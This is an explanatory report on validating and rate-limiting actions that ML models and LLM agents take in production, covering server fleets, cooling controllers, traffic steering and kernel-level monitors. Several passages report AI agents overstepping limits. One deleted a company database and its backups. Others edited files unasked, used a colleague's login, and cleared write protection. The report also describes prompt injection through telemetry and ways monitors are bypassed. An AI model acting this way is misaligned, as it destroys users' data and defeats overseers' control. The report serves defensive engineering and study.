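# Safety validation and rate limiting of automated actions generated by machine-learning models in production systems

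## What is an automated action, and what can go wrong with it?

An automated action is a change to a live system that a machine-learning model proposes and that software can carry out without a person doing it. Examples include rebooting a server, rerouting network traffic, deleting a table from a database, and adjusting a cooling plant, as a learned controller does in Google's data centres. The component that makes the change, such as a cluster manager, valve controller or command shell, is the actuator. The learned rule or model that turns observations into proposed actions is the policy. A policy can be a small numerical model that decides many times a second, or an agent built on a large language model that reads text, chooses tools and issues commands.

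Safety validation checks an automated action before it runs, and rate limiting caps how many actions run in a given period. Operators combine the two with gradual rollout and monitoring of the results, because each safeguard misses some failures that another can stop.

### A fleet of 10,000 servers

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company has 10,000 servers, and a model monitors them for disk errors, memory faults, and crashed processes. For any server, the model can propose a drain, which moves the server's work elsewhere and keeps new work away, followed by a reboot. No person approves the individual proposals.

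*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a real service much like the one in the example. Narya predicted which host machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud would fail, then chose whether to close each one to new virtual machines, move its existing ones, restart its operating system, send it for repair, or do nothing. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* (Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues) reports that Narya's successor has run since 2024 and has cut reboots by over 36%.

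Narya was useful but often wrong. Engineers confirmed the suspected fault in 79.49% of the machines it flagged (its precision), and it flagged 50.7% of the machines that turned out to have such faults (its recall). If 100 of the 10,000 servers were about to fail, a model with the same precision and recall would flag about 64 servers, of which 51 would be failing and 13 would have no confirmed fault. It would miss the other 49 failing servers.

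### How acting differs from predicting

If those 64 flags go to an engineer as a list, the engineer loses some time on the 13 mistakes. If they go to an actuator, work running on 13 servers is lost or has to be moved, and correcting the prediction afterwards does not recover the hours of work an interrupted job lost. With language-model agents, the damage can also build up within a single task, because each step starts from the state the previous step left. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that a minor error early in such a sequence can cascade into high-impact actions.

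Speed matters as much. A person who misreads a dashboard may reboot one or two servers before noticing, but software that makes the same mistake continues until something stops it. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 servers needs 8,000 to hold its work. Draining 13 healthy machines is a nuisance, but draining 2,001 at once leaves too few servers for the work, even though each drain would have looked harmless by itself. The blast radius of an action or a faulty policy is how much of the system it can affect.

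The least obvious difference is that a model's actions can change the data it later encounters. *Performative Prediction* (2020) named and formalized predictions that change what they predict, as when traffic forecasts alter the traffic. In the notation of a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that a model with parameters $\theta$ encounters once it is in use. An ordinary test measures the model's average error on data collected before deployment, but the error that matters in production is its average on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which shifts again with every retraining. In the server fleet, if the model reboots a machine that was about to fail and so prevents the failure, the log records a healthy machine with alarming disk errors. A model retrained on that log would learn to ignore disk errors. Levy and colleagues found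 a related problem in Azure's older fixed rules, which always applied the same remedy and so left no record of what another remedy, or none, would have done.

The two cases differ in how much authority the model has, not in the type of model. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in network and IT operations, distinguishes between the authority to read, to draft a change and to apply it. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run commands.

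### The path of one action

Server 4,217 starts to log disk-controller errors. In a well-guarded fleet, what happens next has six steps.

1. Proposal. The policy turns the readings into "drain and reboot 4,217". Doing nothing has to be among its options, so that this step can filter out needless work. *HardwareDx* (2026), on a model that picks repairs for datacentre machines, gives a simple rule: if the predicted chance that the machine passes its next test without a repair reaches a set threshold, the model recommends no action. A timeout that clears by itself then does not cost a spare part.

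2. Validation. A validator is any check that allows, changes or refuses a proposed action before it runs. Here it might ask whether 4,217 holds the last copy of some database and whether the readings are recent. It exists to catch actions that are wrong in themselves. After a refusal the system uses its fallback, some simple and trusted behaviour, such as leaving the server alone and opening a ticket.

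3. Admission. The approved action waits for a slot. A rate limit caps the number of actions per hour, and a concurrency limit caps the number in progress at the same moment. Both address the 2,001-drain problem, which a check that looks at one action at a time cannot see. Narya had both: rate limits to prevent capacity shortages and cascading failures, and a cap on how many machines in a cluster one rule could close to new work at once.

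4. Execution. The actuator drains the server and reboots it, or gets halfway. This step has to catch partial failures and conditions that changed after approval. In one Narya trial 51 machines attempted a restart that preserves their virtual machines, and none succeeded, because preliminary checks on the machines failed.

5. Measurement. An outcome metric records what happened to the system or its users. Narya's was the number of interruptions per 100 virtual machines per year. Measurement catches actions that looked right beforehand and were not, but it takes time: Levy and colleagues watched each machine for 10 to 30 days before they trusted the result. The time between the first harmful action and the alarm is the detection delay.

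6. Correction. Operators stop the policy, return it or the system to an earlier state (a rollback), and put wrongly drained servers back to work. That keeps one mistake from becoming tomorrow's mistake as well.

More information about an action's effects is available at later steps, but there is less chance to prevent harm. A validator can block a harmful reboot, but it can only estimate the outcome from the readings. Measurement after the reboot shows the actual outcome, but it can only help prevent a repeat.

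### Where bad actions come from

Two groups of engineers have listed reasons automated actions go wrong, with little overlap. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) attributes failures of small learning agents on Azure servers to bad input data, inaccurate models and delays. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that approves a coding agent's commands, lists excess initiative, mistakes about how much a command could affect, hostile instructions, and a model pursuing its own goal, though Anthropic said it was not then seeing the last of these in practice. A fleet controller built on a language model is exposed to all of these problems.

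Input data can be bad without looking broken. For example, a drop in processor frequency can be a sign of a failing chip, but if an update makes processors slow down to save energy, healthy machines will show the same drop. Levy and colleagues give this case only as a possibility, but they had a similar problem in mid-2020, when a firmware fix caused one prediction rule to flag many more machines, including healthy ones.

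A model can also be inaccurate when its data is good, for instance because it has too little of it. Levy and colleagues removed the safeguards from their learning algorithm and simulated it on a disk-controller fault. In 27% of runs it settled almost entirely on a single remedy, and in 19% of those runs the remedy was the worst one available.

A stale decision was right, or at least reasonable, when it was made, but conditions have since changed. Azure's original procedure closed a suspect machine to new work, tried to move its virtual machines, waited seven days and then forced out any that remained. If the machine was still healthy after a week, the warning had probably been false, and customers suffered an unnecessary interruption. In faster systems, a decision can become stale within seconds. A 30-second stall in one of Wang and colleagues' agents left an idle processor running at high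 speed.

The best-known case of a mistaken blast radius happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent deleted the company's production database and all volume-level backups in a single call to the cloud provider, as its founder recounts in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent later "confessed" to guessing and skipping verification. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but there is much firmer evidence that the agent had production-level access and that one call could reach the backups.

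Initiative beyond what the user authorised is harder to recognise, because it looks like diligence. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one midway, and had another model play the user from there on. They tested three current models in three situations:

| Situation | Overstepping, per 100 sessions |
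|---|---|
| The user only asks questions; the model edits files | 6 to 31 |
| The model's login fails; it uses a colleague's | 1 to 6 |
| A file is write-protected; the model gets round the protection | 87 to 94 |

The last row is ambiguous because a model could mistake the protection for a fault it should fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated that test with an explicit rule against touching read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped touching these files entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. These situations are designed to tempt models to overstep, so the figures do not estimate how often models do so in daily use.

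They do fit with an earlier benchmark, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which gives agents harmless tasks and counts their unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, highlights the benchmark's most awkward result: deleting the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%. Written limits evidently help a great deal, but only where somebody thought to write them and, on Lim and Neo's evidence, not with every model.

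Hostile instructions can reach an operations agent through anything it reads, including its own monitoring data. Anyone who can send a request to a web server can put text into that server's logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry that led agents to compromise the clusters they managed. Sanitising the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

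### What a validator has to satisfy

Computer security researchers worked out the requirements for a checking component long before learned policies were used on servers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, because otherwise its decisions can't be trusted. It must always be invoked; if some programs may skip it, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise there is no basis for believing that it meets the first two requirements. Later formulations add a fourth requirement by separating "always invoked" from "cannot be bypassed".

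Anderson's example of a system that fails is GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. It confined each program to its own memory, but suspended that check whenever its supervisor program acted on a user's behalf. One could count the supervisor itself as the monitor, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

In the server fleet, a model that proposes reboots through the validator can bypass it if the model also holds a password for logging in to the servers. Retries and emergency scripts must pass the validator's check too, and the model's account must not be able to change the validator's rules or thresholds. Lim and Neo recorded GPT-5.6 Terra removing a safeguard that it was able to change. The model met a write-protected file, correctly identified the flag that protected it, cleared the flag and carried on, in a log that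 reads like routine maintenance.

Recent monitors for language-model agents address Anderson's requirements directly. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the machine's input and output, on the grounds that a monitor placed where the agent calls its tools covers only the actions the agent declares. *Tether* (2026) provides machine-checked proofs that a required policy cannot be bypassed, but the proofs cover only the policy engine. A separate component has to infer what a command is doing from low-level system calls. Using a learned classifier as the validator, as Anthropic does for coding agents, gives up Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can test a large model completely.

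Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it has. *Agenra* (2026) states that its monitor, which checks agents' tool calls, cannot enforce a missing rule, and that if a compromised directory returns the wrong address, the monitor will correctly follow its lookup rule to that address.

### False blocks and misses

A validator can wrongly refuse a harmless action, called a false block, or wrongly allow a harmful one, called a miss. The false-block rate is the share of all harmless proposals that the validator refuses, and the miss rate is the share of all harmful proposals that it allows. Anthropic uses the statistical names for these measures, false positive rate and false negative rate.

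Because most proposals are harmless, a low false-block rate can still produce many false blocks. Suppose the fleet's model makes 1,000 proposals a month, 20 of them harmful, and the validator has a false-block rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%. It blocks 18 harmful actions, misses 2, and blocks about 20 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks are mistakes. A stricter setting might halve the miss rate to 5% but raise the false-block rate to 10%. It would then stop one more harmful action a month and block about 78 more harmless ones.

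Whether this is a good trade depends on what each error costs. With $p$ the share of harmful proposals, $m$ the miss rate, $b$ the false-block rate, and $C_m$ and $C_b$ the cost of one miss and one false block, the expected cost per proposal is

$$p\,m\,C_m + (1-p)\,b\,C_b.$$

In the example, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 78 times as much harm as a false block. That is doubtful for rebooting a single server but easily true for deleting a database, which is a reason to set the validator differently for different actions. Kairos starts from the same dilemma, that a monitor which can only allow or refuse actions must err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

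False blocks also cause harm. Levy and colleagues describe a machine that a model had given a 0.7 probability of failing. Nobody acted on the warning, and about 31 hours later the machine crashed, taking 17 virtual machines offline for about 74 minutes until they came back on another machine. A validator that refuses to drain such a server produces the same result.

False blocks are also hard to count, because a blocked action has no outcome from which to tell whether it would have done harm. Narya's designers had the same problem when they compared remedies, so they set aside 5% to 10% of decisions for random exploration. This let them keep collecting evidence on every permitted remedy, including doing nothing where that was an option.

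## How can written rules screen an action before it runs?

Software can check each proposed action against rules written in advance, such as "refuse any drain that would leave a database with a single copy." A page of such rules is small enough to test completely, which is Anderson's third requirement, and the same facts always produce the same answer. The rules can fail when those facts are wrong or when a situation arises that nobody foresaw.

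### Five checks on one drain

Suppose the fleet's model generates a proposal to drain server 4,217, give its jobs 600 seconds to move elsewhere, and reboot it. Five kinds of rules can screen that proposal.

A format and range check examines only the proposal. It tests whether server 4,217 exists, whether "drain" is a permitted action, and whether the waiting time is between, say, 60 and 3,600 seconds. If the model writes 6 seconds instead of 600, the check can refuse the action or clamp the value to 60, the nearest permitted one. Clamping works for quantities such as waiting times, but it would be dangerous for server numbers because the nearest valid number could belong to a different server from the one intended.

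A precondition concerns the current state of the system, such as whether the disk readings are less than five minutes old or whether another server holds a copy of the same database. Tests of such conditions can be unreliable. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes how engineers paired each test of a new cluster with a program that repaired whatever the test found wrong. The delay between test, repair and retest made some tests pass one moment and fail the next, and a repair that followed an unreliable test could leave the system in an inconsistent state. The drain also involves a delay, between the check and the reboot. If two minutes pass, the server with the other copy may fail in that time, so the actuator should test the precondition again immediately before it acts.

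An invariant is a condition that must remain true after every action, so checking it requires predicting the state that the action will produce. The invariant "at least 8,000 servers stay in service" is easy to check because each drain removes exactly one server. "No server exceeds 80% load once the drained jobs have moved" is harder because the check has to predict where the jobs will land, and a learned predictor can be wrong. Building known facts into the predictor partly addresses this. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends doing so for cooling plants, where a prediction that more heat will need less cooling power must be wrong.

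In a dry run, the actuator lists the changes it would make without making them. For the drain, it lists the jobs and their destinations. If a careless name pattern makes the command match 400 servers instead of one, the list is 400 servers long and a simple rule can block the command. Dry runs are especially useful for commands that a language model writes as free text, because their effects are hard to predict from the wording. A dry run covers only the effects that the actuator can calculate, so a job may still crash when it moves.

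A permission scope limits what the model's account can do, whatever the model proposes. The fleet's model needs permission to drain and reboot servers, but not to log in to them or delete storage. Google's engineers used to make changes by logging in to machines with full administrator rights. They replaced those logins with small programs that carry out specific operations for authorised callers and record each request and who made it. At PocketOS, a scope without the right to delete storage volumes would have blocked the agent's call.

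### Rules around cooling plants

In 2018, Google combined several of these checks in a learned controller that directly adjusted its data-centre cooling. The 2016 version only recommended settings, and operators who vetted and applied them by hand complained of the effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the newer controller.

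Every five minutes the controller took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discarded low-confidence combinations and checked the others against safety constraints that the operators had written. From those that remained, it picked the combination predicted to use the least energy. It sent these settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them. Operators could return to the older on-site rules at any time.

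The local check let operators keep control of the final limits even if the cloud software was faulty. However, having two checks helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same broken thermometer, both will approve the same bad setting.

Google also confined the controller to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. Even so, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, as the training data grew. These figures compare the plants with their own past performance, so other changes during those months may explain part of the improvement. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that critics had already faulted Google's 2016 report of a 40% cut in cooling energy for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Gamble and Gao don't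 say how many actions either check refused, which is a bigger omission for the purposes of validation.

Later work is more open about how the filtering is done. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar algorithm to the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes their controller generated 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of 12 settings, all within fixed limits. An ensemble of neural networks, trained separately on the same records, then predicted the energy use of each candidate and its effect on 24 quantities that had to stay within bounds. For a quantity with an upper limit $u$, the controller kept action $a$ only if

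$$\mu_a + \alpha\,\sigma_a \le u,$$

where $\mu_a$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma_a$ is how much they disagree, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Say the limit is 27 degrees, the average prediction is 26.2, the disagreement is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 2. The left side comes to 27.2, so the controller drops the action although the average prediction was safe.

Limits on settings are stronger than limits on predicted states. *Energy-Efficient Cooling*, a summary of the work, gives an example of each. One rule forbade setting a chiller's water below 40 degrees Fahrenheit, and another forbade actions that would bring the surrounding air below 45. Software can guarantee the water setting because it controls that number, but it can only predict the air temperature. Luo and colleagues say that their state limits hold if the prediction model is correct, and they made manual adjustments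 where it was not. The disagreement term helps with unfamiliar conditions, but networks that learned from the same records can all be wrong in the same direction. Neither measure formally guarantees the state limits, so the building's management system kept its safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

The controller saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the existing rules, which ran the plants on alternate days. Weather and equipment condition also varied, so the controller's exact share of the savings is uncertain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the result as evidence from two live field experiments, not from a broad, lasting rollout.

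Another approach is to train the controller to respect the limit. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on past operating records, with a penalty that grew as the air temperature in front of the servers approached and passed a threshold. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a commercial data centre, it saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy and broke no safety or operational limit. That is a good record, but 2,000 hours is a short time in which to observe rare events. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, seeing none in that time would still be compatible with about one every 670 hours, at 95% confidence.

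A rule can block an action that would cause overheating, whereas a penalty only discourages it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that correcting a policy's actions after it chose them, combined with pretraining on examples to imitate, led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives the risk of overheating as a reason for training in a simulator instead of on the live plant. According to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres is still at an early stage.

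### Rules around a language model that steers traffic

Language models can now do a similar job for web traffic, and one study counted what the rules caught. Chauhan and Pendyala (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, put 15 openly available models in charge of HAProxy, a program that spreads incoming requests over several servers. They tested the models on fleets of three, five, seven and nine servers. About a third of the servers in each fleet were faulty and returned an error on 5% of requests. Every 10 seconds for 10 minutes, the model read each server's error rate and load. It could then change a server's share of traffic (its weight, from 1 to 100), drain it, put it back into service, or do nothing.

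The software checked the model's plan against three rules before it reached HAProxy. A plan could contain at most three actions, drain at most one server, and change a weight by at most 50 points. The software dropped any extra drains and reduced larger weight changes to 50 points.

The rules altered 194 of 11,889 plans, or 1.63%. Of these, 120 contained a weight change of more than 50 points, 62 would have drained several servers at once, and 12 contained too many actions. No plan set a weight outside the permitted range, so a range check alone would have caught none of them. The share of steps altered rose from 0.56% with three servers to 2.38% with nine, because larger fleets had more faulty servers and the plans would have removed them together.

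| Model | Steps on which a rule fired | Share of runs in which it drained exactly the faulty servers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 5.2% | 25% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 4.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 3.3% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0 350M | 0% | 0% |

Granite 4.0 350M, in the last row, never triggered a rule because it never drained a server, so this result is not evidence of competence.

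Chauhan and Pendyala could count these cases because their logs record the model's proposed plan separately from the plan that ran. Suppose a model proposes cutting a server's weight from 100 to 10, and the rule limits the cut to 50 points. A log of only the executed actions would show a change from 100 to 50, and the model would look as careful as one that had proposed 50. With both plans on record, engineers can compare models, notice when a new version triggers the rules more often, and replay old proposals against a stricter or looser rule before they adopt it. The logs don't show how much harm the original plan would have done, so engineers need a simulator or a trial without the rule to measure that.

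Chauhan and Pendyala found that most models with more than roughly 3 billion active parameters (those used to process any one piece of text) cut user-facing errors by around 88%, and they credit the limit on drains with preventing catastrophic overreactions. But they ran no model without the rules, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

The worst result also came with all three rules in force. In one three-server run, Qwen3.5 2B caused nearly eight times as many failed requests as leaving HAProxy alone. Sending all traffic to the faulty server would only have tripled the errors, from 1.7% to 5%, so for part of that run there was probably no server taking traffic. The limit on drains never triggered in any three-server run. A model that drains one server per cycle can empty such a fleet in 30 seconds without breaking a rule, because the three rules limit only the size of each step. An invariant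 limits the state that the steps can produce together, and one requiring at least two servers to stay in service would have blocked the second drain.

Correct drains left fewer servers to share the load, and no rule measured the resulting slowdown either. In the runs with larger models, the response time that 95% of requests stayed under rose from 15.6 to 40.4 milliseconds.

### Searching for the rules that are missing

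People tend to write rules after an accident. REGUARD, a system for learned network controllers, looks for the accidents first. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, start from the observation that a search for the controller's lowest score mostly turns up network outages, in which every controller does badly. They search instead for the largest regret, which is how much better something else would have done under the same conditions:

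$$R(e) = J(\pi^*_e; e) - J(\pi; e).$$

Here $e$ is a scenario, such as a sequence of changes in bandwidth, $J$ is the total reward over that scenario, $\pi$ is the learned controller, and $\pi^*_e$ is the best alternative for that scenario. Nobody can compute the best alternative in general, so for two of their three controllers Hè and colleagues run several established hand-written methods and take whichever scores highest. A better alternative might exist, but it would only make the gap larger, so the gap they find is a lower bound on the controller's worst avoidable failure. How close the bound is to that failure depends on the quality of the search and of the alternatives.

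REGUARD then turns the failures into rules in three steps.

1. It compares the controller with the successful method, decision by decision, and marks the states in which the controller was too aggressive or too cautious.
2. It describes those states by thresholds on what the controller can observe. The thresholds are percentiles of normal operation, such as "load in the lowest quarter of its usual range".
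3. When a live state matches a rule, REGUARD nudges the action or restricts the choice of actions. Otherwise it leaves the controller alone.

Park is a controller that assigns jobs to servers. In the scenarios that REGUARD found, Park sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions. One of the resulting rules flags a state as risky if the arriving job is small, the slow server has a backlog, and a particular fast server would still be lightly loaded after taking the job. Other rules then determine which fast servers are allowed, and Park chooses among them using its own ranking. An engineer can read these rules to see what is wrong with the controller.

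Hè and colleagues tested Park and two others: Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video, and Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data. The gaps for Sage and Park are percentages of achievable performance or completion time, while Pensieve's are on a logarithmic scale. Each gap in the table is an average over many scenarios. The largest single gaps were 5.14 for Pensieve, 70.2% for Sage and 203.8% for Park.

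| Controller | Average gap in normal conditions | Average gap in the scenarios REGUARD found | Share closed by the first set of rules | Average gap after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% | 1.24 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% | 2.4% |

In each round, REGUARD searched for new failures of the controller with its current rules in place, then relearned all the rules. For Park, the three-round experiment started from a gap of 33.5%.

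Retraining the controller on its failures instead would change its behaviour everywhere. In these tests, retraining widened the gap in normal conditions by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and fifteenfold for Sage. The rules act only in matching states, and they narrowed the normal gap by 19 to 36%. Against failures found by two other search methods, the rules closed 90% and 99% of the gap for Sage, but against failures found by a third, they closed only 22% for Pensieve and 36% for Park. REGUARD searches for failures in simulators and emulated networks, and mistakes by these three controllers only reduce performance. Using the same search for the server fleet would require a simulator good enough to represent the loss of a database copy.

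### Rules inside the operating system

Agents that write and run their own commands can take far more actions than a controller with 12 settings. The programs they start can also do things that don't appear in any tool call, so a check on tool calls misses them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs open files, start other programs and connect to the network.

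Of 2,116 statements in the instruction files that 64 software projects wrote for coding agents, 64% were instructions to do or not do something, and the kernel could enforce 607 of them. Some depend on a single event, such as "never delete files in this folder", while others depend on the order of events. One project's rule, written in ActPlane's language, stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have succeeded since the last change to a source file. A similar rule for the fleet could block any reboot command unless that server has been successfully drained since its last job started.

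ActPlane enforces rules about where information goes by attaching labels to programs and files. A program that reads a file of passwords acquires the file's label, and so does anything the program writes. If a rule bars anything with that label from the network, the kernel can block the connection, however many steps separate it from the original file. ActPlane can block an action, kill the program responsible, or only notify the agent, and it reports which rule applied and how to comply. An agent may add rules for itself but cannot weaken those in force before it started. This prevents an agent from removing a protection, as GPT-5.6 Terra did in Lim and Neo's test when it cleared the flag that protected a file.

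Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 recorded tasks, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 obeyed it. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of tasks, compared with 45 to 54% for four alternatives. One alternative, ActPlane without its explanations, detected almost as many violations as the full version, but the agent then complied after only 31% of those detections, compared with 98% with explanations. However, the full version wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 tasks that obeyed the rule, compared with one for the version without explanations.

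In a second test, a language model read the descriptions of 361 office and administration tasks before the agent started, and wrote rules for 303 of them. The other 58 descriptions contained nothing concrete that the kernel could check. The agent did something unsafe in 106 of the 361 tasks when it ran without ActPlane, and the rules stopped 78 of those actions (74%). Rules also fired in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without them. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

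Some of the misses were harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane isn't designed to assess. Others happened inside a separate service, such as changes to a database, where ActPlane couldn't detect them. This second gap is a problem for operations work. The PocketOS deletion, for example, was a call to a cloud provider, and the kernel of the agent's machine would have registered little more than an outgoing connection. Only a permission scope at the provider's end can distinguish a deletion from a harmless request.

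### When the facts behind a rule change

A rule can also do exactly what its writers intended and still destroy data. Google once ran a storage cluster that held several petabytes for Bigtable, its database system, on machines with 12 disks each. To reduce delays, engineers configured the cluster not to use the first disk on each machine. A year later, automation checked whether machines were safe to wipe and set up afresh, using the rule that a machine with an unused first disk had no storage configured. Every machine in the cluster met that condition, so the automation wiped all of the cluster's Bigtable data at once. Google had several real-time replicas of the data.

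This action would have passed a format check, a permission check and a dry run, because the automation's job was to wipe machines and the list contained the machines it had selected. The mistake was treating an unused first disk as proof that a machine was empty. The two had coincided until somebody changed the disk layout for an unrelated reason. Google advises caution about relying on implicit safety signals like this one.

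In a smaller example, the HAProxy study instructed the models to restore traffic to a server gradually once its error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals. But a drained server receives no new requests, so its error rate falls to zero even if nobody has repaired it. In 80% of runs, at least one server went in and out of service repeatedly. Of the 149 runs that at some point had drained exactly the faulty servers, 83 had undone this by the end.

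Both problems can be fixed by testing the condition that matters. Before a wipe, the automation could look for data on the other 11 disks, or require a record that the machine's owner had released it. Before restoring a server, a controller could send it a few test requests. Outdated numerical thresholds are harder to notice. If the fleet's traffic doubles, a limit that marked the lowest quarter of normal load last year may now match almost nothing, and the rule stops firing without an error message. The separate logs of proposed and executed plans also help here, because they can show that a rule that used to fire every week hasn't fired for two months and is worth checking.

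## What can a check guarantee, and what should happen when it refuses?

Each rule in the HAProxy study limited a single step. A validator that keeps a record of earlier actions can enforce much more. But no validator can enforce every requirement, and validators can meet some requirements only by refusing a lot of harmless work.

### Which requirements a validator can enforce

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can achieve if it watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a forbidden one. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements that something bad never happens. A requirement (in security research, a "policy") has to meet three conditions to count as one:

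- Each run of the system complies or not by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the requirement, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The rule "Never reboot a server that still has jobs on it" meets all three conditions. "Every server with a pending security update eventually reboots" fails because the reboot might still come however long the update has waited, so no finite log can prove a violation. Requirements that something good eventually happens are called liveness properties. "The agent's actions reveal nothing about customers' data" fails because telling whether an action depends on the data requires comparing it with what the agent would have done with different data.

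A deadline turns the update requirement into a safety property, because we can prove from a log that reaches the 31st day that a server missed a 30-day limit. But Schneider points out that halting a program cannot enforce a deadline in clock time, because the clock keeps running. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined his result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The fleet's validator can prevent a drain, but it can only observe a disk failure or the passing of midnight.

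Schneider's result also implies that a validator that refuses every action enforces every safety property, because halting more runs never breaks one. A useful guarantee must therefore also limit interference. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of checks on tool-using language-model agents, calls a check sound if no sequence of proposals can get a violation past it, and transparent if it never alters a sequence that would have complied anyway.

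Monitors can enforce more properties if they can do more than halt the program. In *Edit automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program did not attempt. Such a monitor can enforce the liveness property "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment until the program attempts the confirmation, then releasing both.

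Ray proves that a check which must allow or block each action on the spot cannot guarantee that every payment is eventually confirmed. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm. The same problem applies to a rule that every drained server in the fleet eventually returns to service. The validator can refuse the drain, but it cannot make the model return the server, so another component has to do that, such as a timer that returns any healthy drained server to service after an hour.

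### Three requirements for one agent

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and moves money for a user, under three requirements:

1. Never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
2. Never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap.
3. After the user revokes access, send nothing more.

The revocation rule needs one bit of memory. The cap needs a running total for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent cannot change. If the cap is $1,000 and the agent has already sent a recipient $900 that day, the check allows another transfer of $100 but refuses one of $101. Ray proves that a check that receives correct facts can be both sound and transparent for exactly those safety properties whose relevant history it can track.

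How the check tracks that history affects whether the people who maintain the rules can use software to find out in advance if a set of rules can ever block anything. They can if the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed limits. If the rules use two counters that can also go down, and test them for zero, no program can answer that question for every set of rules. Caps, quotas and revocations can all be written with counters that only go up and fixed limits.

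The email rule is different because no counter can determine whether a text contains personal information. A person or a model has to judge, and will sometimes be wrong. Nobody can recall a sent email, so each miss is permanent, and the risk of a miss grows with repeated attempts. If a judge misses 1% of violations and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A miss rate of 0.25%, which is 5% divided by the 20 attempts, would keep the total risk below 5%.

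For any miss rate, the information available to the judge limits how low the false-block rate can go. Adding judges with the same information cannot lower that limit. Engineers can still set the judge's threshold from examples so that the expected miss rate stays under a target, but the judge may then block most or even all harmless actions. Ray did this for 23 models that judged 132 instructions, 35 of them malicious. With a target of 5%, every model blocked everything. With a target of 10%, one of the better models, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

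Those figures reflect the sample as much as the models. Each threshold was set using about half of the 35 malicious examples, but this method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a perfect judge. An operator who wants a tight guarantee on a rare kind of harm therefore has to collect or construct enough examples of it first.

### Actions that leave no way out

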